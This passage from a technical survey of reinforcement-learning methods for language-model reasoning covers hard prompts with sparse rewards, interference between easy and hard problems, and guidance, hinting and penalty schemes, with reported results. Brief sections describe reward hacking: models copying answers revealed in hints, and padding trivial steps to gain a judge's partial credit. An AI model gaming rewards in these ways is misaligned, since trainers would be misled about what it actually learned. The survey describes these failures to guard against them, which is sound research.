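These results may also help explain the unlearnable prompts. In the puzzles, a success on any rule strengthens the same general skill, so successes on different rules add up. The 156 unlearnable prompts in Chakma and colleagues' runs produced about 330 mixed groups per run. That might be plenty for learning one shared skill. But the prompts' dissimilar gradients suggest that each problem needs something of its own, which the model would have to learn from an average of about two groups. No experiment has tested this explanation on full-sized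 language models.

### Interference between easy and hard prompts

Real training sets mix difficulties, and all the prompts change the same parameters. Suppose a batch contains a hard prompt with pass rate p_h and an easy one with pass rate p_e, and write w for p(1 − p). As shown earlier, the gradient of a pass rate is wΔ, where Δ is the average passing score minus the average failing score. If the two Δs have equal length and c is the cosine of the angle between them, a small step along both gradients changes the hard prompt's pass rate in proportion to

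w_h (w_h + c w_e)

If the hard prompt's pass rate is p_h = 0.01 and the easy prompt's is p_e = 0.3, then w_h = 0.0099 and w_e = 0.21. The hard prompt's pass rate falls if c is below −0.047, so even a slight conflict is enough to reverse its progress. Equally slight agreement (c = +0.047) would double the rate at which it improves. The hard prompt's gradient is too small to do comparable harm to the easy prompt. GRPO's division by the standard deviation moves the threshold to about −0.22, which makes reversal less likely, but the easy prompt still affects the hard one more than the reverse.

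Tom Schaul and colleagues named this kind of imbalance ray interference in 2019. The learner improves first on tasks where it already earns reward, and these improvements slow its progress on the others. Qu and colleagues demonstrated it with two problems, one easy and one hard. Trained on the hard problem alone, the model usually earned nothing until a lucky success, after which it learned quickly. Adding an easy problem on an unrelated subject made it learn the hard one much more slowly. Their accounts conflict on the effect of adding a related easy problem. The main text describes a slight speed-up, while a figure caption describes slower learning than with the hard problem alone.

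They then added easy problems, with pass rates of about 30%, to their 256 hard ones:

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |

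HMMT is usually a harder competition than AIME. When the training mix included 1,000 easy problems, the model lost most of its pass@1 gain on the hard set but did far better on both competitions. The value of training on hard prompts in this experiment therefore depends on whether the trainer wants to solve those problems or raise scores on typical tests. The easy problems here would count as medium in other studies, so the competition results also support training on problems of medium difficulty.

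Interference is probably not the only cause of the worse results on the hard set. If the batch size stays the same, adding 1,000 easy problems cuts the hard problems' share of each batch to a fifth, which would slow progress on them even without interference. The two-problem experiment is better evidence for interference, because the unrelated and related easy problems started with similar success rates but had different effects.

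*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* applies the same idea to problems outside the batch. After an update on a rollout with advantage A, the log-probability of an answer to another problem changes by approximately

learning rate × A × (score of the rollout · score of the other answer)

A negative product means that reinforcing a correct answer to one problem makes the answer to the other less likely. The researchers found that, during training, the model gave steadily lower probability to correct answers that the original model had written. Pass@256 fell below the original model's after about 300 steps, although average accuracy kept rising.

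Falling probability for old answers is weak evidence by itself, since a model can change its style and still solve the same problems. The drop in probability between two checkpoints also went along with a drop in pass@128, which is stronger evidence. For example, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math model sometimes reasons in program code and sometimes in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, so training favoured it everywhere, including on Minerva, a set of science questions where code had worked better.

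Their remedy, SELF, trains only on problems for which the model's single most likely answer is wrong. This is a loose definition of hard, since a model can still solve such a problem 40% of the time. On AIME 2025, pass@1024 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 67.6% before training, 58.6% after GRPO and 72.0% after SELF, while pass@1 was about 14% with both methods. Training on harder problems may therefore preserve the range of problems a model can solve. But SELF also replaces the usual KL penalty with one that discourages the model from forgetting its original answers, so the choice of problems may not explain all of the improvement.

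### New problems or more reliable answers

Training on hard prompts is meant to help models solve problems that they could not solve before. Whether it does is still in dispute, as *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes. The most detailed attempt to find out is *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), which compared the performance of 20 published models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on physics and mathematics problems with that of the models they started from. Those starting models all wrote long chains of reasoning already.

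Yang divides each change in accuracy into three parts. Finishing is the part due to completing more answers before the token limit. Reliability is the part due to getting a larger share of completed answers right. For example, if a model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 60% of those right, its accuracy is 30%. If training raises these figures to 80% and 65%, accuracy rises to 52%. Finishing accounts for 19.5 of the 22 points gained. Reach, the third part, is the trained model's score on problems that the original model got wrong in all eight completed attempts, minus the original's score on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight. The subtraction corrects for problems that a model misses by chance.

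With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing answers within the limit. Much of the gap between the original and trained models closed when the original models had more tokens. On the problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the original models scored 44% at that limit and 80% at 64,000 tokens, compared with 68% for the trained models at 4,000. Where the original models already had enough tokens, the gain was mostly in reliability.

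Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed only five of them. The original model solved most of the others in further samples. In a separate check, 26 decisive steps from the trained models' correct solutions all appeared in the original models' samples. For 17 of them, the original models' wrong answers contained the step but did not follow it through.

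*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar finding on a smaller scale. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 29 GSM8K problems it had previously gotten wrong. The untrained model could solve all 29 within 64 samples, but it already solved them in 23.5% of single attempts, so correct samples were not rare on these problems.

The evidence against reach is less complete than these numbers suggest. Yang counts a problem towards reach only if the original model finished all eight attempts at it. Problems that the original model never solved, but on which it left some attempts unfinished, accounted for about a third of the gain for models trained under tight token limits and about a tenth for the others. Counting these problems towards reach would raise it to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, a model trained for 3,000 steps. ProRL v2 also accounts for two of the five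 confirmed physics problems, although longer training was not associated with greater reach across all the models.

Low reach would also be expected if training gets little signal from problems the model never solves, so low reach does not show what would happen with enough successes. In a small experiment by Yang, repeated training on 60 hard physics problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's solve rate on them from 10% to 28%, but did not help on the other hard training problems or the held-out problems. The gains reached further when Qu and colleagues trained on hard problems alone, with pass@16 on HMMT rising from 53.0% to 63.8%, or about three more problems out of 30.

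## Ways to supply the missing signal

Giving successes more weight cannot help with a problem the model never solves. A trainer can still use the problem by adding easier ones that teach the missing skill, showing the model part of a solution, or looking for information in the wrong answers.

### Easier problems of the right kind

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied what happens when a model never succeeds, using a puzzle that needs no outside knowledge. The puzzle is based on a star graph, which has several branches running from a centre. Given a list of the connections, the centre and the end of one branch, the model must write the path between them. The main task had ten branches with ten nodes on each path, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved it during training. Choosing a branch at random and following it correctly would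 succeed one time in ten, so the model probably could not follow even one branch without a mistake.

They tried four algorithms on these graphs:

- Dr. GRPO, with groups of five.
- VinePPO, which samples extra rollouts from before and after each reasoning step and credits the step with the change in their average reward.
- Progress Rewards, which does the same but has a different model, called the prover, write the extra rollouts.
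- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, a relative of pass@k training that aims for at least one success among N attempts.

All four methods stayed at zero, although VinePPO and Progress Rewards ran for about five times as long as the others. On graphs with three branches and three nodes per path, where the model started at about 20%, all four learned the task.

VinePPO and Progress Rewards are meant to provide dense feedback, so their failure needs explaining. The advantage of a step is

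A = V(text up to and including the step) − V(text before the step)

where V is the average mark of a few rollouts that continue from that point, three in this experiment. If they all fail, the advantage is 0 − 0. For example, if a continuation succeeds with probability 0.001, all six rollouts around a step fail 99.4% of the time. The advantages of all the steps also add up to the final reward minus the value at the start, because the terms in between cancel. The method can therefore spread a reward over the steps that led to it, but it needs some successes to spread.

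Prakash and Buvanesh tried two better provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half of the steps had a nonzero advantage with the weaker prover, and more than half did with the stronger one. The model being trained still solved nothing, and its output often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the model. A step that lets a strong prover finish may not help a model that can't finish from there.

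Encouraging more varied output did not help with hard mathematics problems. When Qu and colleagues added a bonus for randomness or loosened the clipping, their model's output became more and more random, but no more of the problems became solvable. Training for pass@k made results worse as k grew.

Changing the data worked for the graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh kept Dr. GRPO as it was and mixed easier graphs into the training set in equal proportion:

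| Easier graphs added | What the model learned | Hard graphs solved? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 branches, 5 nodes | To search several branches | Yes |
| 2 branches, 5 nodes | To try two branches, then answer | No |
| 5 branches, 2 nodes | To look up one connection in the list | No |
| All three kinds | To solve every kind of graph | Yes |

The easy problems in both unhelpful mixtures gave plenty of reward, but a model could solve them with a method that fails on the large graphs. The weaker prover shows why the mid-sized graphs helped. It trained only on graphs with five branches and five nodes, yet it solved 65% of the large ones. Once the model has learned to search, the large graphs are no longer hard prompts, and it can keep learning from the rewards it earns on them.

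This test favours transfer because one procedure solves every graph. Mathematics problems have less in common, and Qu and colleagues found that easy ones interfered with progress on their hard set. Problems the model solved about 60% of the time interfered more than those it solved about 30% of the time. Mixing all available difficulties, as Prakash and Buvanesh recommend, therefore makes sense when the easy problems require the same skills as the hard ones.

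### Starting from part of a solution

Many hard problems come with a written solution. In Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), Qu and colleagues use the beginning of that solution to raise the pass rate, but never train the model to write it:

1. They cut the solution off at several evenly spaced points and have the untrained model continue from each.
2. They keep the shortest beginning from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random one that covers less than a quarter of the solution.
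3. They put this beginning in the prompt after the problem, with an instruction to study it and complete the solution.
4. They train with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the problems. The model writes all the rollouts itself.
5. They test the model without guidance.

The table shows the effect on the 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each, and on two competitions. The last two rows are for supervised fine-tuning on the same material.

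| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
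| Fine-tuning on beginnings plus the model's own completions | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |

When the model trained on hard problems alone, guidance raised the average pass rate by only two points but pass@16 by ten, so it mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at least occasionally. Guidance helped most when 1,000 easy problems were mixed in, raising the pass rate on the hard set from 2.2% to 14.0%. POPE therefore seems to protect learning on hard problems from interference, as well as making successes less rare.

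### Why guided practice can transfer

A guided rollout begins from a place that the model would seldom reach alone, so learning to finish from there need not help at test time. Qu and colleagues argue that it helps indirectly. Let r be the probability that an unguided rollout reaches a useful intermediate point, and c the probability that the model finishes correctly from there. Ignoring other routes to the answer, the unguided pass rate is

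p = r c

If r = 0.01 and c = 0.02, then p = 0.0002, and only about one in 600 groups of eight contains a pass. If guided practice raises c to 0.5, p rises to 0.005 even if r does not change, and about one group in 25 contains a pass. Ordinary training on the unguided version can then raise r.

The argument holds only if guided and unguided rollouts pass through similar points. Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, which may bring a guided rollout close to points that an unguided one reaches. To test this, Qu and colleagues changed the instruction to make the model continue without repeating or paraphrasing the given part. As they predicted, the model got better at the guided problems but worse at the unguided ones. Success with guidance is therefore a poor measure of what a model has learned.

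### Hints written by the model itself

SAGE, the self-hinting method of Liao and colleagues, gives a hint only when every rollout in a group fails. The model then reads the reference solution and writes a short plan without the worked steps. It samples a new group with the plan in the prompt and, if every rollout fails again, moves to a more detailed plan, up to a third level. Very detailed plans would be counterproductive, since a group in which every rollout passes also provides no learning signal.

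SAGE reduced the share of prompts that never yielded a correct rollout from 40.2% to 30.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 10.3% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 1.2 to 2.0 points higher than with GRPO for the three models, but each figure comes from the checkpoint that did best on those benchmarks. Training also took 2.3 times as long on Qwen2.5-7B. A faster version, which chooses the hint level from the previous epoch's results, took 1.2 times as long and gained 0.2 to 1.1 points.

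The hints mattered more when nearly all the training prompts were hard. On 4,500 prompts that Qwen3-4B had never solved during an earlier run, training without hints eventually lowered its accuracy, even with 32 rollouts per prompt. Liao and colleagues think the model overfitted to the few prompts it could solve. With hints, accuracy rose steadily. Plans that the model rewrote as it improved worked better than plans written before training, even when each prompt had ten prewritten plans.

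### Correcting the update for the hint

Guided training raises the pass rate with the hint, but the goal is a higher pass rate without it. Deleting the hint when computing the scores does not solve this problem. When Liao and colleagues did this, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%, because the rollouts and the scores then came from different distributions.

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, compute the scores without the hint but also correct for how the rollouts arose. They multiply the advantage of each token by

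π(token | problem, earlier tokens) / π_old(token | problem, hint, earlier tokens)

where π is the model being updated and π_old the model that wrote the rollout. This is an importance ratio, a standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution. If the hint gives away the answer 117, the model may write "117" with probability 1 after reading the hint and 0.001 otherwise. That token then has a weight of 0.001. A step that the model would probably have taken anyway keeps nearly its full weight.

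The correction has a less obvious consequence on hard prompts. Write p for the pass rate without the hint and q for the pass rate with it. If we apply the ratio to whole rollouts, its average value is

among guided passes: p / q

among guided failures: (1 − p) / (1 − q)

Each guided rollout y is weighted by the ratio π(y | problem) / π(y | problem, hint). Guided rollouts are sampled with probability π(y | problem, hint), so the denominator cancels when the ratio is averaged. Summing over all passing texts then gives p, the pass rate without the hint, and dividing by q, the pass rate with the hint, gives the average weight of a guided pass. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, that weight is 0.002, while a guided failure has an average weight of about 2.

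With q as the baseline, the expected update is therefore

p(1 − q) S₊ − q(1 − p) S₋

where S₊ and S₋ are the average passing and failing scores without the hint. All scores average to zero, so (1 − p) S₋ = −p S₊, and the expression reduces to p S₊, which is ∇p. An exact correction removes the bias completely, but it also brings back the tiny gradient of the original hard prompt. It leaves the failures with large weights too, and these add noise.

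*Off-Context GRPO* weights each token by its own ratio instead of using the exact weight, which is the product of all the token ratios in the rollout. Most token ratios are probably near 1, so a guided pass keeps far more influence than a weight of p/q would give it, but some bias remains.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on 595 problems from MATH that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 64 times each. For guidance, they used the shortest portion of the reference solution (the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of it) that led to at least one correct answer in eight rollouts. The table shows accuracy without guidance on three mathematics test sets and on the training problems. The two smaller models trained on their own hard problems.

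| Model | Tests: GRPO | Tests: POPE | Tests: Off-Context | Training: GRPO | Training: POPE | Training: Off-Context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.7% | 1.0% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.5% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.6% | 17.9% | 19.4% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

Off-Context GRPO had the best test average at every model size, though the smaller models' results come from single runs. Unlike POPE, two other methods that start from partial solutions scored below plain GRPO on both smaller models, so uncorrected guidance can hurt performance.

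The test gains may have little to do with solving hard problems. The 3B model improved on the tests with Off-Context GRPO, although it solved almost none of its training problems. POPE raised the model's pass rate on those problems to 6.1% but hardly improved its test results. About two-thirds of the 7B model's improvement over GRPO came from one test set, Gaokao2023, on which GRPO's three runs also varied most.

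### Hints that reveal the answer

Because the verifier checks only the final answer, a model can pass by copying that answer from a hint. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* demonstrates this in a simulation without a language model, where each hard problem requires four difficult decisions. A program trained with the full solution in view learned to copy the answer at the end, and its accuracy without the solution was 1%, the level of chance. The paper also describes a real language model that answered in a few tokens and earned high rewards when trained with full hints, but did poorly without the hints.

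The method that the paper proposes, RGPO, reveals solutions gradually and keeps only what works:

1. In the first epoch, the model gets no hints.
2. After each epoch, the hint for a problem grows by one segment of the solution if every rollout failed, and shrinks by one if any passed.
3. The model writes some rollouts without the hint. It then writes new solutions with the hint and, where available, the verifier's feedback on its earlier attempts.
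4. A guided solution is kept only if its reward is higher than that of every unguided one.
5. Supervised fine-tuning then makes the kept solutions more likely after the original prompt, without the hint, while GRPO continues on the unguided rollouts.

This is a form of distillation (training one model on another's output) in which the teacher is the same model with extra information. The fine-tuning update does not shrink with p, so it can raise the odds of a rare solution by a similar factor with each update. In a simplified model with two possible responses, the expected time to learn grows with ln(1/p), while for GRPO it grows at least as fast as 1/p. Going from p = 0.01 to p = 0.0001 doubles ln(1/p) but multiplies 1/p by 100.

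In the simulation, the reference solutions were wrong about three of the eight kinds of difficult decision. RGPO reached 99.5% on new hard problems, while GRPO stayed at zero. Fine-tuning on the references reached 12.8%, and RGPO without the test in step 4 reached about the same. RGPO kept an average of 7.4 guided solutions per run, which was enough because the same decisions recur across problems, as the search procedure did in the star graphs.

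With Qwen2.5-3B, RGPO averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7% for GRPO and 21.8% for the best earlier method that used guidance. But if the hint has grown to include the answer, a solution that copies it passes the test in step 4 even if the reasoning is invalid, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to give that answer to the original prompt. Withholding the last part of the solution from the hint would be a simple precaution.

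### Penalizing every wrong answer

If no hint is available, a group with eight failures still contains some information, namely eight texts that do not work. GRPO ignores it because every rollout equals the group mean. Nie and colleagues replace the group mean with a fixed reference:

A = 2R − 1

The Sign advantage gives every pass +1 and every failure −1. This equals subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the 0/1 reward and doubling the result, so the expected update is 2∇p, where p is the probability of a pass.

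Even the groups without a pass push in the right direction on average. The average failing score is −∇p/(1 − p), because anything that makes failures as a whole more likely makes passes less likely. Multiplying it by −1 and by the probability (1 − p)^G that all G rollouts fail gives

(1 − p)^(G−1) ∇p

In the experiments with Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K and groups of four, Sign reached 73.8% over seven runs, while GRPO reached 28.4%. Step size doesn't fully explain the difference, because another rule reached 45.9% with a smaller expected update than GRPO's but a nonzero advantage in silent groups.

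This result is weaker evidence of a cure for sparse rewards than it looks, because the failures were probably not arithmetic errors. The untrained model scored 25.5% in the main test, but 81.4% when Nie and colleagues sampled answers of up to 512 tokens for a separate analysis of 200 questions. In that analysis, GRPO scored 85.3% and Sign 93.2%. Training had cut answers off at 256 tokens, so many of the all-fail groups may have consisted of answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Penalizing a fault that all the failures share is an efficient way to remove it.

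Other results also suggest the benefit depends on the setting. With groups of eight, Sign led by only 4.1 percentage points (85.8% to 81.7%). On MATH-500, the models trained with groups of eight averaged lower with Sign (29.3%) than with GRPO (32.3%). The weakest model, Qwen3.5-2B, did not improve with Sign.

### Why suppression alone is unreliable

Wrong answers to a hard problem may have little in common, in which case suppressing one mostly moves its probability to the others. Suppose a model gives wrong answer A with probability 0.6, wrong answer B with probability 0.399 and the right answer with probability 0.001, each controlled by its own logit. The table shows the relative change in each probability after a step of size 0.1 against the sampled answer.

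| Sampled and penalized | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −3.2% | +4.8% | +0.8% |
| B | +4.8% | −7.2% | −1.2% |

Penalizing wrong answer A raises the probability of wrong answer B far more than that of the right answer, and penalizing B makes the right answer less likely. The right answer gains an average of about 0.015% per step, weighted by how often each wrong answer occurs. The theorem holds, but this average gain is more than 50 times smaller than the individual changes.

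The signal-to-noise ratio gives the same picture. Under the assumptions used earlier for a single prompt, every rollout now has a weight of 1 or −1, so the noise no longer shrinks as p does. Compared with a baseline equal to the true pass rate, Sign multiplies the ratio by

4p(1 − p)

This is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.04 at p = 0.01, so the hard prompt needs about 25 times as many rollouts for an equally reliable update, on top of the factor of 25 it already needed.

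Strongly suppressing failed samples can also make the output degenerate. When the failure probability is close to 1, Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning gives failures very large negative weights. Prakash and Buvanesh found that their model then wrote longer and longer strings of repeated characters. A strong KL penalty prevented this, but the model still did not learn the task.

### Penalizing some tokens more than others

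Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, soften the penalty at tokens with high entropy, where many next tokens were plausible. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups to GRPO and sets the advantage of each token in a silent group to

all rollouts pass: α H

all rollouts fail: −α (H_max − H)

where H is the entropy at that token, H_max the highest entropy in the rollout and α a constant. With α = 0.1 and H_max = 2, a token with entropy 0.1 in a failed rollout gets −0.19, and one with entropy 1.8 gets −0.02. The idea is that high-entropy tokens often mark a choice between lines of reasoning, which the model should stay free to make differently.

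Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, RL-ZVP's accuracy was 2.8 points higher than GRPO's for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 5.2 points higher for Qwen3-8B-Base. The larger model solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a batch at first. Its accuracy dropped sharply during the first 200 updates under GRPO but rose smoothly under RL-ZVP.

Le and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, using the smaller model and three benchmarks:

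| Treatment of silent groups | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ignored (GRPO) | 46.8% |
| +1 or −1 for every token | 46.9% |
| Entropy weights, all-pass groups only | 47.8% |
| Entropy weights, all-fail groups only | 47.3% |
| Entropy weights, both | 49.9% |

The second row is nearly the Sign rule, and here it gained nothing, which supports the view that Sign's large gain came from a fault specific to its setting. This comparison doesn't cleanly test the entropy weights, though, because ±1 is also much larger than most of the advantages they produce. Size matters a good deal, since the gain disappeared with α = 0.05, and accuracy fell to 45.8%, below GRPO, with α = 0.3.

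### Grading wrong answers step by step

Some wrong answers are better than others. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, have a second language model compare each failed solution with a reference and find its first error. If T is the share of steps before that error, the failed solution gets the reward

1 / (1 + e^(−β(T − γ)))

and a correct answer gets 1. With β = 10 and γ = 0.5, a solution that goes wrong at once earns 0.007, one with two sound steps out of five earns 0.27, and one with four out of five earns 0.95.

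The judge has the reference, so it does not need to solve the problem itself. Taking several votes makes its verdict more reliable. Chen and colleagues prove that such rewards speed up learning in a two-step toy task. They also report that models of 7 to 32 billion parameters perform better on average, especially early in training, but not on every benchmark.

Partial credit can reward real progress, which a uniform penalty cannot do, but it makes training depend on the judge. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail, seven of them at the first step, and the judge credits the eighth with two correct steps out of five. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get, just as it amplifies a small format bonus. The advantage is equally large if the judge credited those steps by mistake. A model could also learn to pad the opening with trivial steps,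 which earn credit without bringing the answer closer.

### Solutions from a stronger model

A trainer can avoid the search for a first success by supplying correct solutions from a stronger model, but a comparison by Liao and colleagues suggests that this is risky. They trained three models on the same 15,000 mathematics prompts, with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as the teacher's solutions, and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks.

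| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.8% | 37.8% | 65.8% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% | 68.7% |
| GRPO with the model's own hints | 23.9% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| GRPO with hints from GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 41.0% | 68.5% |
| One teacher solution in each group | 14.7% | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Fine-tuning on teacher solutions | 8.2% | 23.2% | 41.5% |

Fine-tuning made all three models much worse. LUFFY, which adds one teacher solution to each group, helped only Qwen2.5-7B. Liao and colleagues attribute the damage to how far the teacher's text was from the model's own. Long teacher solutions may also have taught the models to write answers that exceeded the limit of about 8,000 tokens.

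The evidence suggests that solutions the model writes itself with help work better than solutions written by someone else, but distillation can still help. Fine-tuning helped two models in the film-quotation experiment, where there was no reasoning style to imitate. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, CHORD, which mixes expert solutions into reinforcement learning with a changing weight, averaged 21.1%, compared with 19.7% for GRPO.

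### Less noise or less bias

The methods differ in whether they make the update more reliable and in what they make the model learn:

| Method | Noise on hard prompts | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable easier problems | Lower once the skill transfers | Favours what the easy problems reward |
| POPE and self-hints | Lower, with more passes per group | Trains for success with the hint |
| Off-Context GRPO | Mixed: more passes, but heavily weighted failures | Removes part of the hint's bias |
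| RGPO | Lower | Filters out wrong answers, but not copied ones |
| Sign | Higher | None on average |
| RL-ZVP | Depends on α | Weights tokens by entropy as well as by outcome |
| Step-wise grading | Lower if the judge is accurate | Adds the judge's errors |
| Teacher solutions | Lower | Adds the teacher's style and errors |

None of these methods removes the bias from flawed positives, although step-wise grading could if the judge also checked the solutions that pass. Guidance may even produce more flawed positives, because it makes the answer easier to reach.

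Comparing results across papers cannot show which methods work better, because the papers use different models, prompts and graders. A fair ranking would require training the same model with each method on the same set of hard prompts, and scoring the answers with a grader that accepts correct answers in any format.
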